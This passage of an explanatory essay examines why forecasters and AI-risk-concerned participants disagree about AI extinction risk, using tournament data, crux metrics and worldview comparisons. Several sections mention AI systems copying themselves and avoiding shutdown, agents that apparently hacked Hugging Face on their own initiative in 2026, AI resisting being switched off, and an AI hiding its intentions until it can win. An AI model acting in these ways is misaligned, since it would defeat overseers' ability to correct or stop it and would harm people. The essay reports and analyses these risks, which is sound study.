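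Karger and colleagues recognize that the method could reward conformity. They imagine three people who are asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. Serious research would lead all three to 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. The danger disappears if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer, but skeptics and concerned people don't expect research to lead the other side to their own answer.

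A superforecaster who privately puts the risk of AI extinction at 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.38%, would do best to answer 0.38%. Someone with information that the other group lacks also does best by reporting the median they expect from that group. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to solve this, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams don't solve the problem when people know the same facts but judge them differently. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average.

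Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that, now that the 2022 tournament's medians are public, future forecasters may start from those numbers and adjust them only a little, and the resulting agreement could look like progress. The choice of panel matters too, because people trying to match the tournament's AI experts would aim for a number about eight times as high as people trying to match its superforecasters. Someone would have to decide which group to trust before the scoring began, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about.

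In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still see great value in the method, but they acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. Researchers can observe what happens in those years, so they have also looked for near-term developments that could serve as proxies for the distant outcome.

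## Do near-term events change long-run risk estimates?

The main task of the 2023 adversarial collaboration was to find near-term proxies, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the organizers turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions. Participants spent ten minutes on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four questions.

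### Measuring a crux

An event that would triple your estimate of the risk is a poor crux if you are almost sure that it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore combine the size of a change with its probability, in a measure they call the value of information (VOI). If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the crux question, then:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

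K(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

K(a, b) is how much you should expect your logarithmic score to improve if you forecast a instead of b, when a is the right probability. VOI is therefore how much better you expect to forecast the catastrophe once you know the answer to the crux question.

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The value of information (VOI) from learning whether AI shows this ability is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the crux's VOI is about 2% of the maximum. That was a good score by the project's standards.

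The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is the amount by which an answer should narrow the gap between two people. It starts from a measure of how much they disagree:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

This simplifies to (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b). In other words, it multiplies the gap between two people's probabilities by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, so it reflects both of the usual ways of measuring disagreement. The VOD is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

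VOD = D now − [q × D if C + (1 − q) × D if not C]

Here q is a compromise between their two probabilities for C, which Rosenberg and colleagues calculate by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A positive VOD means the answer should bring the two people closer together, and a negative one means it should push them apart.

### Why skeptics can't expect to be persuaded

A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever put it above 1%. If they thought there was a 20% chance of reaching 1%, those cases alone would contribute 20% × 1% = 0.2% to their current estimate, which is twice the estimate they gave. So a consistent skeptic at 0.1% could not have named a question whose answer was likely to raise their estimate much.

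One skeptic discovered this rule during the project. Their initial forecast was 0.000001%, but they told someone on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. They realized that the forecast must be too low and decided to multiply it by ten. By the end of the project it was 0.0001%, a hundred times the initial figure.

The rule is much less restrictive for someone whose estimate is 25%. She can consistently think there is a 79% chance that her estimate will fall to 5%, as long as she expects it to rise to 100% otherwise. If the two sides converge, it will probably be because the concerned group becomes less worried as years pass without the danger signs they expected. The skeptics would become much more worried only if something they considered very unlikely happened.

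### The best shared crux

The question that most narrowed the gap between the two sides was whether METR or similar evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, it narrowed the gap most for 49. The runner-up, whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked, did so for only seven.

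Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the middle-ranked pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

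The compromise between their chances of a positive finding is about 22%. With that weighting, their disagreement should shrink by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get 21.5 points. (Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7.)

Even this small improvement depends on whose probabilities you use. If Yael's 31.5% chance of a positive finding is right, the average gap in 2030 will still be about 22.7 points, because she can't consistently expect her own estimate to fall. If Blake's 15% is right, the average gap will be about 20.9 points. So learning the answer brings them closer on average only if Yael expects these abilities too soon.

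The skeptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, after a positive finding, but the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The concerned group disagreed about whether a positive finding would be bad news. One member would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Another would be slightly less worried because evaluators would have proved good enough to reveal the behavior by 2030. These two members disagreed in the same way that Maya and Tom did about a failed safety test, but they were real people and belonged to the same camp.

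### What would change each side's mind

The two sides had no other top cruxes in common. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each number is a separate median, so a row doesn't necessarily describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Skeptics' risk if it happens / doesn't | Concerned group's risk if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
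| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
| Major powers officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2% / 24% |
| US requires testing of AI before release | 10% | 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |
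| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% / 25% |

The concerned group cared most about whether researchers were making progress on alignment. Skeptics were more interested in technologies that could kill everyone and in real cases of AI seeking power, such as an AI deliberately swaying an election. These interests fit their belief that killing everyone is hard and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight.

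Learning whether testing had become mandatory would not change the median participant's risk estimate on either side, even though one side thought mandatory testing very likely and the other very unlikely. Economic growth would not change it either. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US had seen 4% annual growth before. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, the concerned group's estimates would change a great deal. But across both groups, ten participants would take such growth as a sign of greater risk, eight as a sign of lower risk and four as neither. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others that such AI had become dangerous.

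Another weak crux was whether AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. The skeptics put the chance at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, but the skeptics' median estimate of the risk would hardly change if it happened. News about AI and mathematics is therefore unlikely to settle the argument about catastrophe.

### Waiting for your own side

Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was about the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and the concerned participants' question was about the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Learning the answer was 1.15% as informative as consulting an oracle for the median skeptic and 2.43% as informative for the median concerned participant.

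Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information than simply defer to friends and colleagues. That is reasonable, but it means the crux doesn't identify the information that would persuade anyone. Most of the skeptics were also superforecasters, so if each superforecaster waits for the others to become worried, none of them may change their mind for a long time.

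The two sides didn't trust each other's experts equally. The concerned group would give some weight to a change of mind among superforecasters. But of the nine skeptics who considered whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates, seven said the answer wouldn't affect their own. "They seem to think very differently to me," one explained. This question would widen the disagreement more than any other. In the median pair, the concerned participant would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't, while the skeptic would stay at 0.0000001% either way. On average, their disagreement would grow by about 10%.

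Small signs of this influence appeared during the project. One skeptic raised an estimate partly because they heard that someone else's was higher than expected. Another doubled theirs because most people's estimates were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds.

### How good was the search for cruxes?

With only 11 people on each side, luck had a large effect on the rankings. When Rosenberg and colleagues drew new samples from the same participants, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' ranking was mostly noise, although the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples.

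The medians also understate what individuals could learn. Learning the answer to their own best question would be worth 5.3% as much as an oracle to the median concerned participant and 9.5% as much to the median skeptic. Nobody estimated the combined effect of several surprises, which could be much larger than the effect of one.

People also imagine different events when they read the same question. If asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned person may picture it defying a government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the definition. They could therefore give different answers even if they would react identically to the same real event.

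Better questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views about AI risk. But an answer that changes two people's views a lot won't necessarily bring those views closer together. A single question is also unlikely to close a large gap. Two people who agreed that one event would decide the matter could be far apart only if they disagreed strongly about whether it would happen, and the participants in 2023 found no such event before 2030.

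### The forecasters who underestimated AI

Some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. One question was when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared this forecast and three others about AI with what happened. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

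| Result | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. That is far too high, because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A ratio of 3 or 4 seems more reasonable.

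The experts' advantage didn't extend to other subjects, and across all 38 resolved questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts made larger errors. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts did better on AI because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI did progress quickly.

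Across all participants, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who are both concerned about catastrophic AI risk, also disagreed about the olympiad. Around the start of 2022, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025, while Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI did win gold by then, an outcome Yudkowsky had considered about twice as likely as Christiano had. That is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the pace of AI, and even weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

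### Should the surprise have changed anyone's estimate of the risk?

A skeptic who was wrong about the olympiad could reasonably keep a low estimate of the risk if that estimate never depended on slow progress. For example, someone who doubts that an AI could kill everyone need not revise that belief because of a mathematics contest. But other skeptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI that dangerous, and the result is directly relevant to their view.

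How far skeptics should move their risk estimates depends on how they interpret the error. Superforecasters expected AI to take 13 years to win olympiad gold, and it took three. The median skeptic in the 2023 collaboration expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future. Moving that date ten years earlier would make almost no difference to the risk before 2100. But if the skeptics overestimated every wait by the same factor, 2450 would become roughly 2120, and they would have to take the possibility of such AI before 2100 much more seriously. One contest isn't enough to tell which correction is right, though a skeptic who relies on long timelines should give the second some weight.

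There is little direct evidence about whether the people who were wrong changed their estimates. The accuracy review uses the risk estimates that participants gave in 2022, so it can't show how they reacted to the results. The closest evidence comes from the nine superforecasters who joined the 2023 collaboration just after the release of GPT-4. One skeptic raised an estimate from 0.1% to 0.12%, citing uncertainty about how fast AI might develop and the possibility that people would come to depend on it. Another lowered theirs because they expected regulation to make the technology stagnate. These changes came two years before the olympiad result, so they don't show how the superforecasters would react to being clearly wrong.

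### The attack on Hugging Face

It is doubtful that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face meets the exact wording of any of the 2023 cruxes, although it looks at first like the sort of real-world demonstration that skeptics had asked for.

The best shared crux requires evaluators to conclude that advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in real conditions or a close simulation. An attack on a software platform doesn't establish all of that, even if it involves some of the same skills. Another question set the threshold for a "warning shot" at more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days, and the attack was nowhere near that scale.

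A third question comes closer. It was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The list of such behavior includes hacking on the system's own initiative, which seems to cover the attack. But stopping a group of agents isn't obviously the same as disabling the model they run on, and the question doesn't specify who should decide. Even if it counts, the participants had expected such an event to change the skeptics' estimates little. Their median would be 0.2% if it happened and 0.12% if it didn't. The concerned group's would be 30% instead of 18%, so the event would leave the two sides further apart in percentage points.

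A skeptic in the 2023 project had explained why even a positive finding from METR might not mean disaster. The AI's abilities might barely meet the threshold, it might have no reason to harm anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to work harder on safety. Someone who thinks this way could see the attack as a useful warning. A concerned person might reply that companies can't count on every warning causing so little harm.

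Public reactions don't reveal much about whether the attack changed anyone's estimate. Hubinger and Hinton both gave estimates two months afterwards. Hubinger gave only one figure, so we can't tell whether his view changed. Hinton's is close to his 2025 estimate, although the two may not cover the same period. Altman changed his position on how fast development should go, but he could have done that without changing his view of the odds. The alignment researchers whom the concerned group had agreed to watch haven't clearly become less worried. Soares was still warning of extinction in March 2026, and Nanda's estimate is still at least 10%, though the other three researchers could still decide whether the group as a whole has moved.

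A better test will be possible in 2030, when most of the cruxes resolve. The 22 participants recorded how they expected each event to affect their estimates, so the organizers could ask for new estimates and check whether they had changed as much as expected. The 2022 tournament also has a question that resolves that year, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

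## Which assumptions lie beneath the risk estimates?

None of the pre-2030 events that the 2023 participants considered would close much of the gap between the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also looked at the groups' worldviews, meaning the broad assumptions that guide how people read evidence across many questions. They compared the reasons participants gave and asked for forecasts far beyond 2100.

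### The next thousand years

Skeptics and concerned participants both expected very capable AI this century. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The question defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The two groups were also fairly close on whether AI would do severe harm within a thousand years. Severe harm meant causing human extinction, halving the population, or pushing average well-being below 4 out of 10.

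| Chance of severe harm from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up.) The concerned group expected the danger to come early and mostly pass if humanity survived it, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over centuries.

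80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this long-run worry among skeptics its main idea. But the agreement is limited, because the median skeptic was still more optimistic about the thousand years than at least three quarters of the concerned group, and severe harm includes a living but miserable population as well as extinction. The groups remained far apart on extinction before 2100, and they disagreed most about what AI would do on its own. The median probability of an AI intentionally killing everyone was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among skeptics. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a much smaller ratio.

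They also disagree about how long powerful AI would take to become dominant. Their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 2045 and 2450. Displacement meant that AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", and some participants didn't think such a change would have to be bad.

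Skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but did not expect it to take over for another 350 years. They explained that the last few percent of tasks could be both important and hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. AI would also need capable robots to control physical resources, and it might run out of useful training data. Even a very capable system might go unused because it cost too much or because governments blocked its deployment. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

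### Slow change or a more capable species?

The skeptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. People have often predicted that a new technology would replace an old one, then found that the old one was more useful, or better loved, than they had thought. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and live almost everywhere, so a plan to kill everyone would have to reach people all over the world. One skeptic pointed to Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada that people can reach only by air or sea, and another to the more than 7 million people in Papua New Guinea who live off the land.

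The concerned group starts from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. Those animals had also survived for a long time, but in a world without humans. One participant expected AI's aims to determine the planet's future for the same reason that humans now shape most of its surface more than other mammals do. On this view, estimating the risk doesn't require knowing exactly how the AI would kill people. A remote town would offer little protection, because the system could spend years reshaping the world until hardly anyone lived out of its reach.

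Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

The comparison with other species seems to be better evidence that humans could lose control to AI than that they could go extinct. Chimpanzees and dolphins can't control what humans do, but they have survived.

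### How much can a long argument prove?

The case for concern has several steps, and skeptics distrust arguments of this kind. If an argument has six independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is only about 26%. One skeptic, Blake, quoted a researcher's remark that people in most fields can check a theory by observation or mathematics, but can do neither for AI risk. Blake expected reality to differ greatly from the theory, as it usually does.

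But this kind of distrust alone can't explain an estimate as low as 0.12%. Suppose a skeptic thinks the risk would be 50% if the argument were sound. A 26% chance that it is sound puts the risk at 13% or more. To reach 0.12%, the skeptic would have to give the argument less than one chance in 400 of being sound. So skeptics need further reasons for their low estimates, such as long timelines or the difficulty of killing everyone, and most gave some.

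Concerned participants replied that comparisons with the past also depend on theory, because someone has to decide which past events resemble advanced AI. One of them, Wesley, denied that the case for concern was convoluted, arguing that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control its goals.

Participants also disagreed about whether catastrophe or avoiding it requires a long chain of events. Teshi, another concerned participant, called the skeptics' approach "default-success" because they list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and multiply the probabilities. Teshi took a "default-failure" approach, listing what must go right to prevent one.

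An estimate based on the steps leading to catastrophe, or to safety, also depends on how many other routes lead to the same outcome. If there are 20 independent routes to catastrophe, and each requires five independent steps that each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance of catastrophe through at least one route is 47%, compared with 3% for a single route. If all 20 routes begin with the same step, such as someone building a dangerous AI, the chance falls to 36%. Many routes to disaster may depend on one such event that people can prevent. The same arithmetic applies to routes to safety, where many safeguards may fail for one shared reason.

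Wesley and Blake ran into this problem on one of their calls. Wesley asked whether humanity's long survival would still reassure Blake if aliens arrived who were far ahead of us cognitively and wanted a different atmosphere. Blake didn't rule out an AI like that, doubted that current safeguards were good enough, and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how this led to a risk of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for countless outcomes that nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley asked, adding that a random rearrangement of all the atoms in the universe would usually contain no humans.

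That comparison is too harsh, since the future starts with billions of people who are trying to stay alive. But Wesley's question is a good one, because unforeseen outcomes help Blake only if most of them are safe. The main reason to think they are is that humanity has survived everything so far, so the two of them are back to asking whether the past is a good guide to life with a more capable species.

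### Will society respond in time?

Skeptics think people will notice the danger and act. One of them, James, compared humanity to an immune system that would respond to harm from AI before anything worse could happen. He also described a "warning paradox", in which AI safety researchers' high forecasts partly explained his own low one, because he expected their worry to lead to solutions. He found it interesting, and perhaps unwise, that he was more confident than the researchers that they would make progress.

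The concerned group pointed out that the world came close to nuclear war several times, and that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. One participant said that even companies that understood the danger might go ahead, because they would see a small chance of causing a catastrophe and a much larger chance of great wealth, and they would keep the wealth while everyone shared the risk.

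James's argument works best if AI causes harm that is serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, and it is weaker if a system hides its intentions until it can win. The skeptics gave only a 10% chance that by 2030 the US would require testing before release, so their confidence can't have come from expecting that law soon. They may have expected governments to act only once the danger was obvious.

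New evidence has most clearly changed minds about this assumption. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 did so because governments and the public had started to pay attention.

### Normal technology or an agent beyond control?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a more developed case for slow change. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they object to treating AI as "a separate species", the comparison that the concerned group finds most natural.

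*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and in diffusion people adopt the products and change how they work. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the large language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use AI to make simple apps. Each stage moves at its own pace. In fields where mistakes can be deadly, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. A model's high exam score is therefore a sign of better methods but a poor guide to its effect on the economy.

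Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They expect people to remain in control and divide the work with advanced AI. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience to accidents and misuse. Aalborg University, which teaches the essay in a course on AI governance, says Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

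People on the other side think a superintelligent AI would be an agent with its own goals and the ability to get around any obstacle people put in its way. They expect it to resist being switched off, even if nobody designed it to, because self-preservation would help with almost any goal. They also think that an agent able to do the work of companies and regulators wouldn't have to wait for them to adopt it. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply only as long as humans do the adopting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people's reasons for liking the essay aren't evidence about AI.

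### Does unfamiliarity make experts skeptical?

Field's reading experiment had no clear effect on experts' views, but Field found a similar divide in the rest of the survey. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals tended to think that we could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge were more likely to say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

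The experts don't divide very cleanly between the two worldviews. Before the reading, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both statements, one from each worldview.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety worried less. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew the term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

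The survey can't show that familiarity with AI safety concepts makes people more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also come first, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Around 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also belonged to. This small group knew the terms and was very worried, which would create some correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

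Field's explanation can also be reversed. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a skeptic could equally attribute their alarm to not knowing the engineering. Ignorance of safety concepts may account for some of the skepticism among busy academics, but it can't account for that of the 2023 skeptics, who could explain instrumental convergence and whose estimates stayed low.

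### Do the two sides want different things?

The disagreement may also come from a difference in values, which evidence could do little to resolve. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other disagreements.

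| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, is typical. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures, including personal AI assistants that block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs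 for a century or more, with no second chance.

Language models might miss values that speakers leave unstated. About 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection rested on at least one premise that the models had to infer, and speakers left out values more often than any other kind of premise. However, the same method can detect values, since it found that they made up a third of the disagreements about AI companions. The 2023 collaboration provides similar evidence. One skeptic said policy should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, because both chances are far too high.

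The guests on one podcast may not represent everyone in the debate, and many of them never had the chance to answer each other. Koçak and colleagues studied what the guests said, and those statements can't show why the guests believed it. A guest who claims that AI won't want power because people design it is making a causal claim, but may find it obvious only because of a broader view of technology. The study gives good reason to doubt that the two sides mainly want different things, but it doesn't rule out that their worldviews differ.

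On any given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, which complicates the idea that concerned people prefer theory while skeptics prefer facts. Pessimists' arguments were a little longer, averaging 5.85 premises compared with 5.47 for optimists.

### Can a worldview be tested?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide on AI as Normal Technology that their view is almost a tautology. They add that two worldviews can contradict each other and still both seem obviously true to the people who hold them. A worldview is more than a prior, though, because it also leads people to make predictions about many subjects besides extinction, and some of those predictions can turn out wrong.

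Economic growth is a good example. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the skeptics. Every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every skeptic. Such growth would favor the concerned group's expectations by a likelihood ratio of about 21, while its absence would favor the skeptics' by only about 1.7. This would test whether the world changes slowly, although it would take decades.

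Fast growth would be a poor test of whether AI is dangerous, because participants couldn't agree on whether it would be a good or a bad sign. Someone can be right about the pace of AI and wrong about its goals, so the assumptions need separate tests. A single product launch is even weaker evidence. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought some of the new converts had misunderstood it. Their thesis depends on how quickly people put AI to use over decades.

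In a fair test, both sides would write down their probabilities in advance, along with what they would conclude from each result. Each would choose half the questions, so that neither could limit the test to subjects that suit it. To test trust in long arguments, someone could collect old forecasts that rested on several unproven steps and count how many came true. To test whether society responds in time, they could list past technologies that prompted early warnings and check how often governments acted before the worst harm. They would have to draw up both lists before checking the outcomes, because people remember famous failures and forget the rest. Even then, the two sides could disagree about how to score a case. One skeptic cited the Y2K computer bug as a scare that came to nothing, but the programmers who spent years fixing it might say the warning worked.

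Yampolskiy's claim that there will be no second chance is harder to test than any of these. LeCun expects AI systems to fail in ways that people can fix. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy can expect the same until the first failure that is too big to fix. A long run of accidents followed by recoveries would be almost as likely on one view as on the other, so it shouldn't change either person's mind much.

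## Why is evidence from AI companies and rival states discounted?

Source discounting means giving evidence less weight because of who produced it, and it can be reasonable. LeCun and Yampolskiy would have to learn about most AI accidents from the companies whose systems caused them. These companies also run most of the tests on their newest models, decide which outsiders may run more, and make money from those models. Governments have interests of their own, especially when a model comes from a rival country.

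### When a warning means little

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. You believe the developer would give this warning 95% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, your new probability should be:

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 33%

Now suppose you think the developer would warn 80% of the time even if the model were harmless, because warnings bring publicity. The likelihood ratio then drops from 9.5 to about 1.2, so the same warning should raise your probability to only 5.9%. You can reach this result without finding a flaw in the developer's evidence, because the drop comes from your belief about the developer.

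People can discount reassurances in the same way. Suppose a concerned person thinks there is a 25% chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer publishes a report calling it safe. She expects such a report 95% of the time if the model is safe. If she expects it only 10% of the time when a model is dangerous, her estimate should fall to about 3%. If she expects it 80% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 22%. So a skeptic who distrusts warnings and a concerned person who distrusts reassurances can both read everything a company publishes and hardly change their minds.

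### Judging the claim and the source together

People are seldom sure how often a source gives false warnings. Suppose you think a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that its developer is equally likely to be careful, warning about 10% of harmless models, or alarmist, warning about 80% of them. If the developer warns that the model is dangerous, your 5% estimate should rise to 10%. Your confidence that the developer is careful should also fall from 50% to 15%, because a warning about a model you thought was probably harmless is more likely to come from an alarmist.

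Someone who already thought there was a 90% chance of danger would move to 95% after the same warning, and their confidence in the developer would fall only to 48%. You both started with the same opinion of the developer and followed Bayes' rule, but you now disagree about the developer.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge a speaker's reliability by what the speaker says. Participants read claims that were either plausible or surprising, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rated the speaker's reliability from 0 to 10. Surprising claims lowered the rating by about 1.1 points, and plausible ones raised it by about 0.5. When the researchers repeated the study with other participants, plausible claims had much the same effect, but surprising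 ones lowered the rating by only 0.2 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. The evidence that a surprising claim damages trust is therefore mixed.

A different result held up better. When people learned that a claim came from an unreliable speaker, they found it less convincing than before. They treated the speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. If people distrusted an AI company that much, its warnings would make them less worried. But the unreliable speakers were characters like a drug addict giving medical advice, and few people are likely to think that badly of an AI company.

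People can also lose too much trust by counting the same warning twice. In the example above, you correctly ended up with a 10% chance of danger and 15% confidence in the developer. If you then judged the same warning again using your lower confidence in the developer, those figures would fall to about 7% and 3%. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, argue that people who are unsure of both a claim and the expert making it overestimate how much they can learn. Their theory predicts that first impressions of an expert's credibility will last and that excessive distrust will be hard to repair.

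### How a slight bias becomes a large difference in trust

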